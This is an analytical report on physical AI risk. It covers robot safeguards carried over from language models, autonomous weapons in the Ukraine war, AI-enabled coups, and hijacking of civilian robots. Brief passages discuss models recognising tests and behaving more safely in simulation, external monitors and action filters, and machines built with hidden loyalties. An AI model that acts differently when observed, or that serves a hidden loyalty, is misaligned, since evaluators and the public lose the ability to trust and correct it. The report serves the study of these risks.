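Part of this argument is already out of date. The Institute wrote in mid-2026 that developers weren't using language models to control robots directly because the models performed poorly. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra narrowly beat the best trained policy on average across RoboDojo's simulated tasks. When someone connects an unmodified model like this to a robot, the model has had no robot training that could have weakened its safeguards. To prevent harm, though, the model still has to recognize the danger in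 the scene, and something still has to stop the arm.

The Institute is also raising money for research on robot safety, which gives it a reason to emphasise the gap. However, its paper lists several methods that did carry over to robots. The Institute cites them to show that the problem is tractable, and they are also evidence against any claim that language-model safety work is useless for robots.

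### Written rules and safety reasoning

Chatbot developers sometimes give a model a "constitution", a set of written rules that it uses to check its own answers. Sermanet and colleagues adapted this to robots. They put the rules in the model's prompt along with an image, a description of the robot's job and an instruction, then asked the model whether the instruction broke a rule. In one example, someone tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, identified a fire hazard and proposed turning off the stove first.

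The researchers also had AI models write rules from images of dangerous situations and from injury reports. With the best set of rules, the model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules. Automatically revising one set raised its agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%, mostly by making the rules more general. This is good evidence that a method used for chatbots can work for robots, but the model still disagreed with people about one time in six. The rules also depend on the robot's vision being accurate. A robot told never to pour hot water near a person could still scald a child if its camera missed the child's hand.

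Reasoning before acting helps too. Jindal and colleagues found that models broke fewer physical limits when they were allowed to reason for longer. They then trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 examples of a fixed routine in which the model lists every object in the image, marks whether each one meets the limit, and points only at those that do. The trained model broke fewer limits than any of the leading models they tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before. But the training examples came from the same process as the test questions, so the improvement might be smaller on questions from other sources.

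Results differ somewhat on whether safety reasoning makes models less capable. In the Google experiment, the training had no statistically significant effect on how accurately the model pointed at objects. Alt and colleagues report that requiring models to reason about safety made them safer but substantially less capable on IS-Bench, a test of interactive household tasks. Pointing at an object is much simpler than finishing a chore, which may explain the difference. If the IS-Bench result holds more widely, companies will be tempted to leave out the reasoning.

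### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the patterns of activity inside a neural network and sometimes change them to alter its behaviour. The Physical AI Safety Institute's founders applied these methods to VLAs. They found that patterns representing meaning survived fine-tuning and were linked to both how the model processed its instructions and what the robot did. Other groups have since observed and controlled features inside VLAs.

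If a pattern for "hot" or "person nearby" survives in this way, a monitor might detect it before the arm moves, but this is not yet dependable. The Institute warns that many of these methods may not work on the separate networks that generate movement in some robots, and that robot datasets may be too small and narrow for one of the main techniques. Finding a pattern also doesn't guarantee that the robot will act on it.

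### Limits that don't depend on the model

Barez favours safeguards outside the model, like the separate scanners that protect workers from robot arms in factories. He suggests zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake.

Limits on speed and force work the same way. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is half its mass times the square of its speed. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms has 5 joules at one metre per second but only about 0.3 joules, a sixteenth as much, at a quarter of that speed. A controller that enforces the lower speed limits the energy of a collision to that smaller amount, whatever speed the model commands.

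Control engineers have a more flexible method called reachability analysis, which calculates when an accident becomes unavoidable. For example, a wheeled robot moving at speed *v* with a maximum braking rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At one metre per second, with braking of two metres per second squared, that is 25 centimetres. A safety filter can let the model drive freely until an obstacle is almost that close and then take over. Researchers are extending this method from hand-chosen quantities, such as distance and speed, to scene summaries learned by neural networks. This could allow the filter to account for hazards such as spills, but it would then depend on the network summarising the scene correctly.

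Developers can also put software between the model and the motors to check each proposed action. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes several versions. Safety Chip checks actions against rules about what may happen and in what order, blocks violations and prompts the model for another plan. RoboSafe checks recent actions as well as the proposed one, which should help when an earlier step makes an otherwise harmless one dangerous. CORE uses camera images to mark out safe regions and filters the commands going to the motors.

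LEASH adds a safety layer that can work with nearly any model. Its planner and three checkpoints are only partly independent because they share one safety policy. This makes their decisions consistent, but a danger missing from the policy could get past all of them. Functional safety engineers would call this a common-cause failure.

Speed and force limits avoid this weakness because they don't depend on interpreting the scene, but for the same reason they can't solve the kettle problem. The safeguards that transfer most reliably therefore protect mainly against collisions. Safeguards for semantic safety still depend on the model, or other software, interpreting the scene correctly.

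### What simulated tests leave unknown

Most of these tests ask a model to judge a description, a picture or a generated video, so they can't show whether it would detect the hand while also tracking the mug, or how it would behave after an hour of routine pouring. A correct answer may still come too late. A test that ends with the model's answer also can't show whether the rest of the robot would have stopped.

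Some language models can tell when they are being tested, and Alt and colleagues also warn that robot models may learn to recognise simulated rooms. If they behaved more carefully there than in real homes, they would look safer than they are. The researchers expect this to happen but don't yet have evidence of it in robots. Tests on real machines would help, but they have the same practical and ethical limits as road tests of driverless cars. Testers could use a dummy hand and cold water, though a capable model might recognise that as a test too.

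To test whether safeguards transfer, researchers would need to give one model the same decision in three forms. The model might read that a child's hand is beside a mug, then see a photograph of the same scene, then control a robot arm that is about to pour into the mug. If it stopped only in the written version, the problem would be vision, but if it recognised the danger in the photograph and still poured, the problem would be in acting on its judgement.

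ASIMOV-2.0 comes close to the first half of this experiment, since it tests the same models on text and video drawn from the same kind of injury reports. But the written scenarios and the videos aren't matched pairs, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from harder or less clear videos. It also involves no moving robot, so it doesn't test the link between judgement and action.

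## What changes when a military unit has no people in it?

When Ukrainian troops attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, they sent only machines forward. Fewer than 100 soldiers planned, supplied and steered the attack from elsewhere, according to The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). The force was uncrewed but not autonomous, because a person controlled each machine. People arguing about robot armies often conflate being uncrewed with being autonomous, although the two have different effects.

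### Remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy

An uncrewed machine has nobody aboard. A person steers a remotely piloted machine and fires its weapons over a radio or cable link. A partly autonomous machine does some of this itself, such as flying the last stretch to a target that a person picked. Once launched, a fully autonomous machine finds, selects and attacks targets without further human help.

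| Control | Example | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Most Ukrainian ground robots | Where to go, what to hit and when to fire |
| Partly autonomous | Drones with Ukraine's TFL-1 module | Which target to hit |
| Disputed | The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 | Which site to attack, but not which object on it |
| Fully autonomous, by some accounts | Late versions of Russia's V2U drone | When and where to launch |

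The TFL-1 lets a one-way attack drone continue on its own after a person has selected its target (Defense One, 2026). The V2U drone is more autonomous. McAuliffe reports in *Lethal algorithms* that Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer in recovered V2Us, and that versions from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication, so nobody could have steered them after launch.

Experts disagree about whether this amounts to full autonomy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements may be true if "end-to-end" autonomy also requires a drone to plan its own mission. McAuliffe notes that reliable numbers don't exist and that autonomous drones seem to be a small share of the millions both sides have used.

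A unit with no people at the front can still need many people. CSIS puts the crew for a single drone strike at three to six, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosives and a commander. The pilot usually flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft steered using video from its camera. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) similarly argues that ground robots don't greatly reduce the number of soldiers an army needs. Their main benefit is that the operator survives if the robot is destroyed.

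### Why jamming moves decisions on board

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a machine uses to receive commands. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is ten kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre away, the noise reaching the machine is 100 times as strong as the commands.

A machine that loses the link to its operator can stop, return or continue on its own. A ground robot that stops in view of the enemy is an easy target, and a small drone can hover only until its battery runs out. Returning requires navigation, which is harder if the enemy is also jamming satellite positioning. If neither stopping nor returning is acceptable, the machine's software has to finish the mission without the operator.

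How much autonomy a drone needs depends on when it loses its link. McAuliffe describes one guidance package that takes over for the last 500 metres, which at 100 km/h is 18 seconds of flight towards a target someone has already chosen. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone struck a Russian tank in this way after losing its link. A drone that has to cover 200 kilometres alone at the same speed flies for two hours, during which the target may move or civilians may arrive. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error on such a flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians, and expects operators to remain necessary for some time.

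Partial autonomy has a large military benefit. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier report based on dozens of interviews, estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. On average, a unit would then need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Many interviewees were officials and manufacturers with a stake in the technology, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Horowitz's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* also lists greater autonomy against jamming among the innovations that helped Ukraine reverse Russian gains.

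Militaries can counter jamming without making drones autonomous by controlling them through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Cables keep a person in control, but they limit range, and RAND notes that blasts, shrapnel and rough ground can cut them. The pressure towards autonomy is therefore strongest for long-range weapons, which can't realistically trail a cable to their targets. Over Kyiv, jamming blocks attack drones that rely on satellite positioning or radio, but autonomous ones still get through, according to a Ukrainian adviser cited in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

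### From Lyptsi to a surrender by cardboard sign

The Lyptsi attack is the best-described early case. The brigade used ground robots carrying machine guns or explosives, FPV drones, and larger drones that dropped munitions. It rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours ahead. The attack took one or two hours. Each machine had its own operator, and the operators shared a video feed. One ground robot got stuck in mud, though soldiers later recovered it. Infantry then moved in to secure the position.

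This account comes from officers in the brigade, who declined to reveal which units took part or how they communicated. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) relied only on a brigade spokesperson's statement about the attack, with no date or details of the positions destroyed. The evidence is good enough to conclude that the machines were remotely operated, which CSIS also reports, but it's weaker on how much damage they did.

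In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade captured a Russian position in the Kharkiv region after two infantry assaults had failed and caused deaths. The brigade sent four remotely controlled ground robots, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives. One blew up the entrance to the bunker. Another stopped outside, and the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign to surrender, according to the brigade's statement in TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*.

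Video shows the surrender, but the claim that no infantry took part in the assault is harder to verify. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) calls it "hard to corroborate", and Washington Monthly (2026) says the capture had "almost no infantry support". The commander told CNN that his unit had taken the position without firing a shot, though the assault involved explosions. *Killer robots*, a New York Times report reprinted in Deccan Herald, adds that an aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way.

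Holding ground is harder than taking it. Ukraine's Third Army Corps claimed that a robot with a machine gun held off Russian troops for 45 days. Its battery needed recharging every two days, so a person or another machine had to service it about 22 times. Most ground robots last only about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, according to Deccan Herald, and soldiers must then hold the position or at least change the batteries. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, compares using ground robots to hold territory with using tanks without infantry.

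### Ukraine's robot operations in 2026

Ukraine's ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Defence Ministry figures in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. Units earn points for successful missions that they can spend on equipment, so they have a reason to log every one.

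Some reports make the share of robot missions that involved fighting look larger than it was. The New York Times wrote that armed ground robots carried out more than 9,000 missions in March. But President Zelensky claimed about 22,000 missions of all kinds for the first three months of the year, an average of roughly 7,300 a month, so the March figure probably includes supply runs.

The combat missions did become more ambitious. The company that took the bunker told AFP in April that it had carried out more than 100 robot attacks and was sending five or six explosive robots at a time, alongside others carrying guns. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an operation near Dobropillya where operators used three aerial drones and two armed ground robots to kill a five-man Russian squad. In Operation Vivaldi, near Lyman, heavy drones carried some ground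 robots behind Russian lines. The Ukrainian corps in charge claimed that the whole operation regained 277 square kilometres, but nobody has shown how much of that gain was due to the robots.

Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) relays Russian claims of the largest reported robot assault, in which 28 ground robots attacked near Lyman on 28 October. Eighteen supposedly carried anti-tank launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives to detonate with the vehicle. The Russian sources say that drones repelled the attack and destroyed all 28 robots. By 6 November, Ukraine had not confirmed the attack, and it was unclear whether infantry took part.

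Russia also uses ground robots in assaults. Axe recounts one attack, as Moscow described it, in which a wheeled robot exploded at a Ukrainian position, a tracked one followed with a grenade launcher, and another laid mines against a counterattack. Ukrainian officials claim to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the General Staff's tally for the whole war since 2022 was 3,213. The two counts may use different definitions, since a robot can be hit more than once or survive, but the gap is still a good reason to treat wartime totals as rough.

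### Strikes in which software chose the target

Autonomy has advanced most in one-way aerial drones, while the best-known robot assaults used remote control. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The Insider, which relays the same New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to the gas station and onboard software selected the target there. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching its target.

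Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe this was the first time Russia had killed people without a human in the loop. McAuliffe calls the strike only partly autonomous, because people chose the general area. Her description seems more accurate, because people put civilians in danger when they picked a gas station, though they left the final aim to software.

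An earlier claim about Ukraine appears in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), where a senior figure in the country's defence industry described a test two years before in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* adds that the drones switched to a mode called "Terminator" near the front, but cautions "if accurate". One industry source isn't enough to establish that the test happened.

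### American plans

The United States is now investing heavily in autonomous weapons. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced a drone-buying programme called Replicator, started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group for the 2027 fiscal year, 240 times as much, according to CSIS. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in April 2026 that the Pentagon would soon announce a command for autonomous warfare.

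The figure is a budget request, not actual spending, and it doesn't show how many units will operate without people at the front. CSIS argues that buying drones is the easy part, and that the US military services still lack shared software to coordinate them.

### Fewer coffins and easier wars

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines makes war politically easier for leaders. Leaders who start a war usually have to justify their own soldiers' deaths to the public. If machines take the soldiers' place, a war of aggression against a weaker country causes less anger at home. Between equally strong countries, leaders may be more willing to risk small clashes, which can escalate. The argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI or on weapons hitting civilians by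 mistake.

American history offers some support for the idea that military action is politically easier when fewer soldiers are at risk. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya didn't count as "hostilities" under a law that limits unauthorised military operations to 60 days, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. Most of the campaign used crewed aircraft, though, so air power had already made military action politically easier before robots could.

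Robots could lower the threshold for using force further than crewed aircraft have, because pilots can still be shot down. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. A downed drone has no crew to rescue. On a smaller scale, after two deadly infantry assaults on the Kharkiv bunker had failed, a third would have been hard to justify, but it was not hard to justify sending four robots.

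The argument has limits. Russia has kept fighting despite enormous losses, so casualties evidently restrain some governments much less than others. Robots also can't yet occupy a country, so a war of conquest still needs soldiers. Lower casualties help defenders too. Ukraine has fewer people than Russia, and if robots make smaller countries harder to exhaust, they may discourage attacks on them.

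Robots reduce casualties among soldiers mainly by physically taking their place, so a remotely piloted robot reduces them as much as an autonomous one. Autonomy could allow larger attacks, however. If each remotely piloted strike takes three to six people, 1,000 simultaneous strikes would need 3,000 to 6,000 people, and an autonomous force could need far fewer.

### Clashes faster than commanders can follow

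Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that uncrewed weapons could lead to escalation by making small clashes more common. Machine speed adds another danger. Suppose two countries' patrol boats face each other, each programmed to return fire within half a second. If one mistakes a flare for an attack, both may be firing before either commander knows anything has happened. Each government would then have to explain that it didn't order the attack, and the other would have little reason to believe it.

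War games provide some evidence, although players don't face real consequences. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND war game involving future autonomous forces, in which the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. That shows how escalation could happen, but a single game with imagined weapons can't show how likely it is.

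In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg found that players responded with more restraint when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

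Both findings can be right. Leaders can hold back more easily after losing a machine than after losing a person, so each incident may be less dangerous. But if leaders send drones to places where they wouldn't send pilots, there will be more incidents. If the number of clashes tripled and the chance that each one escalated fell by half, the expected number of escalations would still rise by 50%. Nobody has good estimates of either change.

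Automated weapons can go wrong even with people in charge. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, largely automated Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British jet and an American one as enemy missiles. Their crews had little time to question the systems, and three airmen died. The victims were on the same side as the crews, so the mistakes provoked no retaliation. The same mistake against a rival's aircraft during a tense stand-off could have started a wider fight.

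Autonomy creates the risk from speed, and can do so in software without a body, as it has in automated financial trading. The added restraint after a loss comes from having nobody aboard, so a remotely piloted drone offers that restraint with much less of the risk from speed.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) sets out the best-known version of the argument about responsibility. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are clearly surrendering. The programmer didn't intend this and may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes. The commander sent it out but didn't choose those victims. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

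Calo's parcel robot raises a similar problem in civilian law, because it injures someone in a way no one foresaw. Military commanders have less of an excuse, because they know they are sending out a weapon and can be blamed for sending one they don't understand into a place full of civilians. Sparrow's argument is strongest when a weapon that tests well makes a rare mistake that neither its developers nor the commander could reasonably have expected.

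In Zaporizhzhia, the accountability gap seems fairly small. Operators chose a gas station in a city, and software chose an object there. Whoever ordered the attack can be asked why that site was a legitimate target, and the answer doesn't depend on the software. Blame would be harder to assign for attacks by drones released to search a large area for targets, as in the alleged "Terminator" test. The commander would still have chosen the area and the time, but might know nothing about any particular victim until afterwards.

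Remotely piloted weapons don't have this gap, since an operator decides when to fire. The gap comes from autonomy, and targeting software running on a server can cause much of the same trouble by recommending strikes that people barely check. A robot's wreckage may even help investigators establish how it operated, though it is less likely to reveal who gave the order. Wreckage in Zaporizhzhia helped experts work out how the drone had chosen its target, and the missing communications hardware in the V2U showed that nobody was steering it.

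### Soldiers who can say no

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about leaders who use AI to seize power. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers, who can refuse, desert or warn others. An army of autonomous machines might obey whoever controls it. Its developers could openly make it loyal to one leader, or build in a loyalty that the rest of the government doesn't know about. The machines wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because plotters have sometimes taken power with a few battalions while other forces didn't intervene.

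Refusals have mattered, but they haven't always been enough to stop an attack. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in anyway.

Remote control may reduce the number of people who could refuse an order, though it doesn't eliminate them. If each person had an independent 2% chance of refusing an unlawful order, the chance of at least one refusal would be 87% among 100 soldiers but 10% among five remote operators. Real refusals aren't independent, because people often wait to see what others do, and one refusal rarely stops an operation. But a plotter can also vet five people for loyalty much more thoroughly than 100.

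Full autonomy could remove even those five. It would also let someone change an entire force's behaviour with one software update, whereas nobody could change the loyalties of thousands of soldiers that quickly. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to build AI that follows the law and refuses to help with coups, and to check it for hidden loyalties. The goal is sensible, but chatbot safeguards don't work reliably in robots, and a military robot would also have to judge who has the authority to give it orders.

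Soldiers aren't a dependable protection either, since they have carried out many coups and massacres, sometimes on their own initiative. Machines under secure civilian control could make it harder for rebellious officers to seize power, provided that the civilians themselves respect the law. Much of the risk therefore depends on who controls the machines and whether several institutions have to agree before the machines can act inside the country.

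For now, an army couldn't carry out a coup with robots alone. Most of its ground robots would need operators, and the machines would have trouble with stairs, barricades and dead batteries. In the longer run, the risk comes from robots having both a body and autonomy. Software without a body can spy on opponents or help plan a coup, but arresting ministers and occupying a parliament require a physical presence. A remotely piloted robot provides that presence, but its operator can still refuse orders.

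### The case for replacing soldiers

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) gives the most developed moral argument for such machines. A soldier who sees someone reaching into a coat may shoot out of fear, while a robot can wait, because losing it costs only money. Machines also don't get angry or want revenge. Arkin, a roboticist, expects they could eventually use more sensors than a person can, process the information faster and follow the laws of war more consistently. They could also record what happened, including abuses by soldiers on their own side.

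The Kharkiv bunker is an example of how waiting can save lives. A robot full of explosives stopped at the entrance, and the men inside had time to write their sign. Soldiers in the same place might have had to shoot or throw a grenade to protect themselves. In January 2026, three more Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman, according to the Lowy Institute. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has claimed that uncrewed systems led more than 100 Russian soldiers to surrender that winter.

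People controlled the machines in the well-documented cases, so they show the advantage of being uncrewed, not of being autonomous. An autonomous robot would have to recognise a cardboard sign as a surrender. A robot that doesn't need to defend itself will hold fire only if its operator or programmer wants it to. Five Russians near Dobropillya died without hearing the machines that attacked them, and nothing indicates that they had a chance to surrender.

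The argument from precision is weaker so far. CSIS's figures show that autonomous navigation makes drones much more likely to hit their targets, but the same report says their precision isn't very high and that Ukrainian forces expect them to strike within a "reasonable radius". A higher hit rate can reduce harm if fewer drones go astray, but it doesn't show that the software can tell a soldier from a civilian, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia couldn't even get around a building.

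Digital records could make abuses easier to investigate, whether a person or software makes the decisions. Ukraine already logs robot missions in its Delta battlefield software. But the army that owns the records usually decides which ones to release, and it has little reason to publish evidence of its own crimes. Independent investigators would need access to the complete logs, including video from before a strike.

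The strongest benefit is in transport. Robots have carried supplies and wounded soldiers across ground where drones can hit almost anything that moves. Even someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons could support these missions, and most of them need only remote control. But the enemy can jam the radio link. An army that insists on human control over every shot then has to use cables, accept losing more machines or cancel some attacks, and its opponent may not have the same rule.

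## What changes when civilian robots are numerous and unsupervised?

A hostile government or criminal gang might be able to take over robots that civilians already own, without having to buy them as armies do. To do this on a large scale, many of the machines would have to be networked and vulnerable to the same attack. The danger also depends on what the machines can do, and the most common robots are mostly the ones least able to hurt anyone.

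### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the most widely used robot counts. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China.

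Figures for other robots are rougher. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) relies on a sample of 238 suppliers that changes each year, and IFR doesn't scale the results up to the whole industry. The report also counts sales, so it doesn't show how many machines are still in use.

Nobody publishes an official world total for robotaxis. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026. China's Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and its rival WeRide had over 1,800 in July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found 1,302 Tesla robotaxis on the Texas state register, though a registered car isn't necessarily in service. These four fleets total a little over 10,000 vehicles, without counting Baidu's.

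| Machine | Latest count | What it measures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million | In operation, 2025 | 806,000 installed in 2029 (IFR) |
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million | Sales in 2025, sampled suppliers | |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | Sales in 2025, sampled suppliers | |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 | Sales in 2025 | 1.2 million shipped by 2030 (Bank of America) |
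| Robotaxis | Over 10,000 | Four large fleets, late 2026 | 1 million in 2030 (Goldman Sachs) |
| Civilian drones | About 2.2 million | China's official register, end of 2024 | |

The humanoid forecast comes from Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), and the robotaxi forecast comes from Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). Both assume enormous growth. Goldman Sachs starts from about 7,000 robotaxis in 2025, so the world fleet would have to grow 2.7-fold every year to reach a million in 2030.

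Company plans also deserve some scepticism. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) relays a report based on unnamed sources that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. Its two fleet-wide recalls suggest that it added only about 100 cars a month between April and November. It would need to add about 1,200 a month to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

The humanoid count includes many machines that do no useful work. An IFR official told Reuters that many went to research institutions and to companies that wanted data for training AI. A robot is supposed to operate autonomously to count as a humanoid, but IFR notes that in current uses a person often has to control it remotely, so the test can't be very strict.

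Adding these totals together would be misleading, because most industrial robots are arms fixed to a factory floor and a robot vacuum cleaner can't do much harm. Robotaxis are the main civilian robots that are heavy, fast and free to move among the public. They are also often unsupervised. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so there would often be nobody inside to notice a hijacking.

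### RAND's hijacking scenario

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, set out the argument that civilian robots could become a means of attack. They work at RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. Their argument has four steps:

1. Millions of connected robots come into use in homes, streets and workplaces.
2. Many of them share a vulnerability. An attacker who finds it, or who can send out a hostile software update, gains control of them all.
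3. An AI helps with the break-in and then directs the robots, so the attacker doesn't need a person to steer each one.
4. The robots far outnumber the officials who would have to stop them, and do serious damage before anyone regains control.

Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, such as a disloyal employee, because it is already inside the house or refinery. They sort the possible results by attacker and severity.

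| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare |
| Organised group | Stalking rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

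The table contains no probabilities. It also has no row for an AI acting on its own behalf, although Vermeer and colleagues discuss that possibility elsewhere.

Their most detailed example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports account for a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Hijacking the machines would let an attacker deliver the explosives, but someone would still have to obtain and load them. The attacker would therefore still need human accomplices, unless robots could do that too.

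The catastrophe in the title of Vermeer and colleagues' paper is a worst case rather than a prediction. The scenario assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and they acknowledge that experts don't agree on when AGI might arrive. They also think the benefits of robots will probably exceed the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could control many of the risks if companies applied them properly.

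Parts of the scenario don't need AGI, however. Robotaxis already drive themselves, so an attacker who controlled a company's dispatch system might be able to block roads just by sending cars to the wrong places. The accidental stall in Wuhan gives some idea of how disruptive that would be. Making the cars hit people would be harder, because the attacker would have to defeat driving software designed to avoid them. A robot that could break into a fuel depot and improvise when something went wrong would need AI much closer to the AGI that Vermeer and colleagues have in mind.

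### A pyramid of safeguards

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards as a pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design, which means a robot should cope with damage and software faults, and if it can no longer work, it should move somewhere harmless and wait. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is laws, including manufacturer liability, compulsory standards and a few outright bans.

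Some of the example policies conflict. One would ban robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources. Others would require wireless receivers for human override, keep-away warnings and emergency shutdown. Each receiver gives an attacker another possible way in, and an attacker could use a signal that shuts down every robot to stop them all on a motorway.

Another proposal is to allow updates only when a robot is parked and plugged into an authorised charging station. This might delay an urgent fix slightly, but it would stop anyone from sending a false update to a moving car. The restriction wouldn't help if a hostile update came from the manufacturer's own servers. Waymo's same-day fix for its flooding fault shows how quickly such servers can change a whole fleet.

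The most distinctive proposal is to restrict combinations of mobility, dexterity and on-board computing. A robot vacuum cleaner can move around but can't open a door, while a factory arm can handle objects but can't leave the factory. A humanoid with a powerful computer might be able to move around, handle objects and keep working without a network connection. Vermeer and colleagues reason that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, so they want designers to justify each capability they add.

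The restrictions would depend on where the robot works. A simple cleaning robot would need few rules in an office and more on a military base, and it would be banned from the Oval Office. Robots with all three capabilities might need careful regulation, or bans from some sensitive places. Vermeer and colleagues would ban only the most extreme combination, a weaponised and generally capable robot with AGI, from every civilian setting.

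The abilities that make a robot useful to its owner also make it useful to a hijacker, so almost any restriction sacrifices some economic benefit. Companies could build machines that comply with the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose.

The limit on computing may be the weakest of the three, because a robot-use agent in the cloud could still make a hijacked robot with a small computer dangerous. The limit would make an attack easier to stop, though, because the agent would depend on a connection that the network operator or the AI company could cut.

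This approach supports the view that systems should be categorised by what they can do and where they operate. Vermeer and colleagues explicitly avoid a single rule for all "robots", which would treat the vacuum cleaner and the humanoid alike.

### Flaws in commercial robots

The second step of the argument, that many machines can share a vulnerability, has the best evidence. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in several robot dogs and humanoids made by Unitree, a Chinese company. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect other nearby Unitree robots on its own. Earlier that year, the two researchers had reported an undocumented remote-access service in an older Unitree robot dog. Unitree said after the September disclosure that it had completed most of the fixes.

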